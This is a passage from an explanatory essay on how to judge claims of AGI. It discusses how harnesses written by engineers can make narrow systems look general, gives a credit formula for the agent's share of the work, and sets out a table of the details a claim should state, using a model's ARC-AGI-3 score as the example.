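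The company could also write a short program that chooses the right harness for each request. The 50 narrow systems would then become one broad system, much like the assistant with 50 specialists, although neither the model nor any harness had improved. Under several definitions, this change could turn a failure into a pass. The program wouldn't help in a 51st field, so a tester should try the system there and record how much work people have to do.

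One way to count that work is Chojecki's default formula, which gives an agent a third of the credit for proposing a change to the system, a third for carrying it out and a third for checking it. If engineers design and write a harness and the agent only runs the tests, the agent gets at most a third. The weights are arbitrary, but they give an agent that writes its own harness more credit than one that relies on engineers to write it.

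People need help with new fields too. A doctor spends years learning from teachers and textbooks, and we don't conclude that doctors lack general intelligence. But a medical student has to work out how to apply what the textbooks teach, while engineers who write a harness do much of this for the model. The comparison would be fairer if the model were given the same textbooks and wrote the harness itself. Models have already written working harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, though this doesn't show that they could do it for medicine.

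### What a claim of AGI has to state

A well-formed claim of AGI needs a definition, a threshold, a comparison group and at least the six details about the system listed below. The last column shows these details for Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3.

| Detail | What to state | Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, date and settings, and whether several models share the work | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, September 2026 |
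| Memory | What the system keeps between calls, sessions and tasks | Reasoning and summaries between calls; no mention of anything kept between games |
| Tools | What the system can use, and whether a tool does the skilled part | None supplied by ARC Prize; testers can't see behind OpenAI's API |
| Harness origin | Who wrote it, when, and whether it is the same for every task | ARC Prize's adapter, using OpenAI's general memory features |
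| Task novelty | What the system and its developers had already seen | Semi-private games in a format that was already public |
| Human help | What people did before and during the test | A general prompt before play; no reported help during it |

Much of this would fit on the harness card that Zhang and colleagues propose, but the card has no entries for task novelty or human help. For Brockman's claim about computer use, OpenAI would have to fill in the details again, because the harness, tools and tasks all differ. It would also have to say how often the agent finishes the work without a person stepping in.
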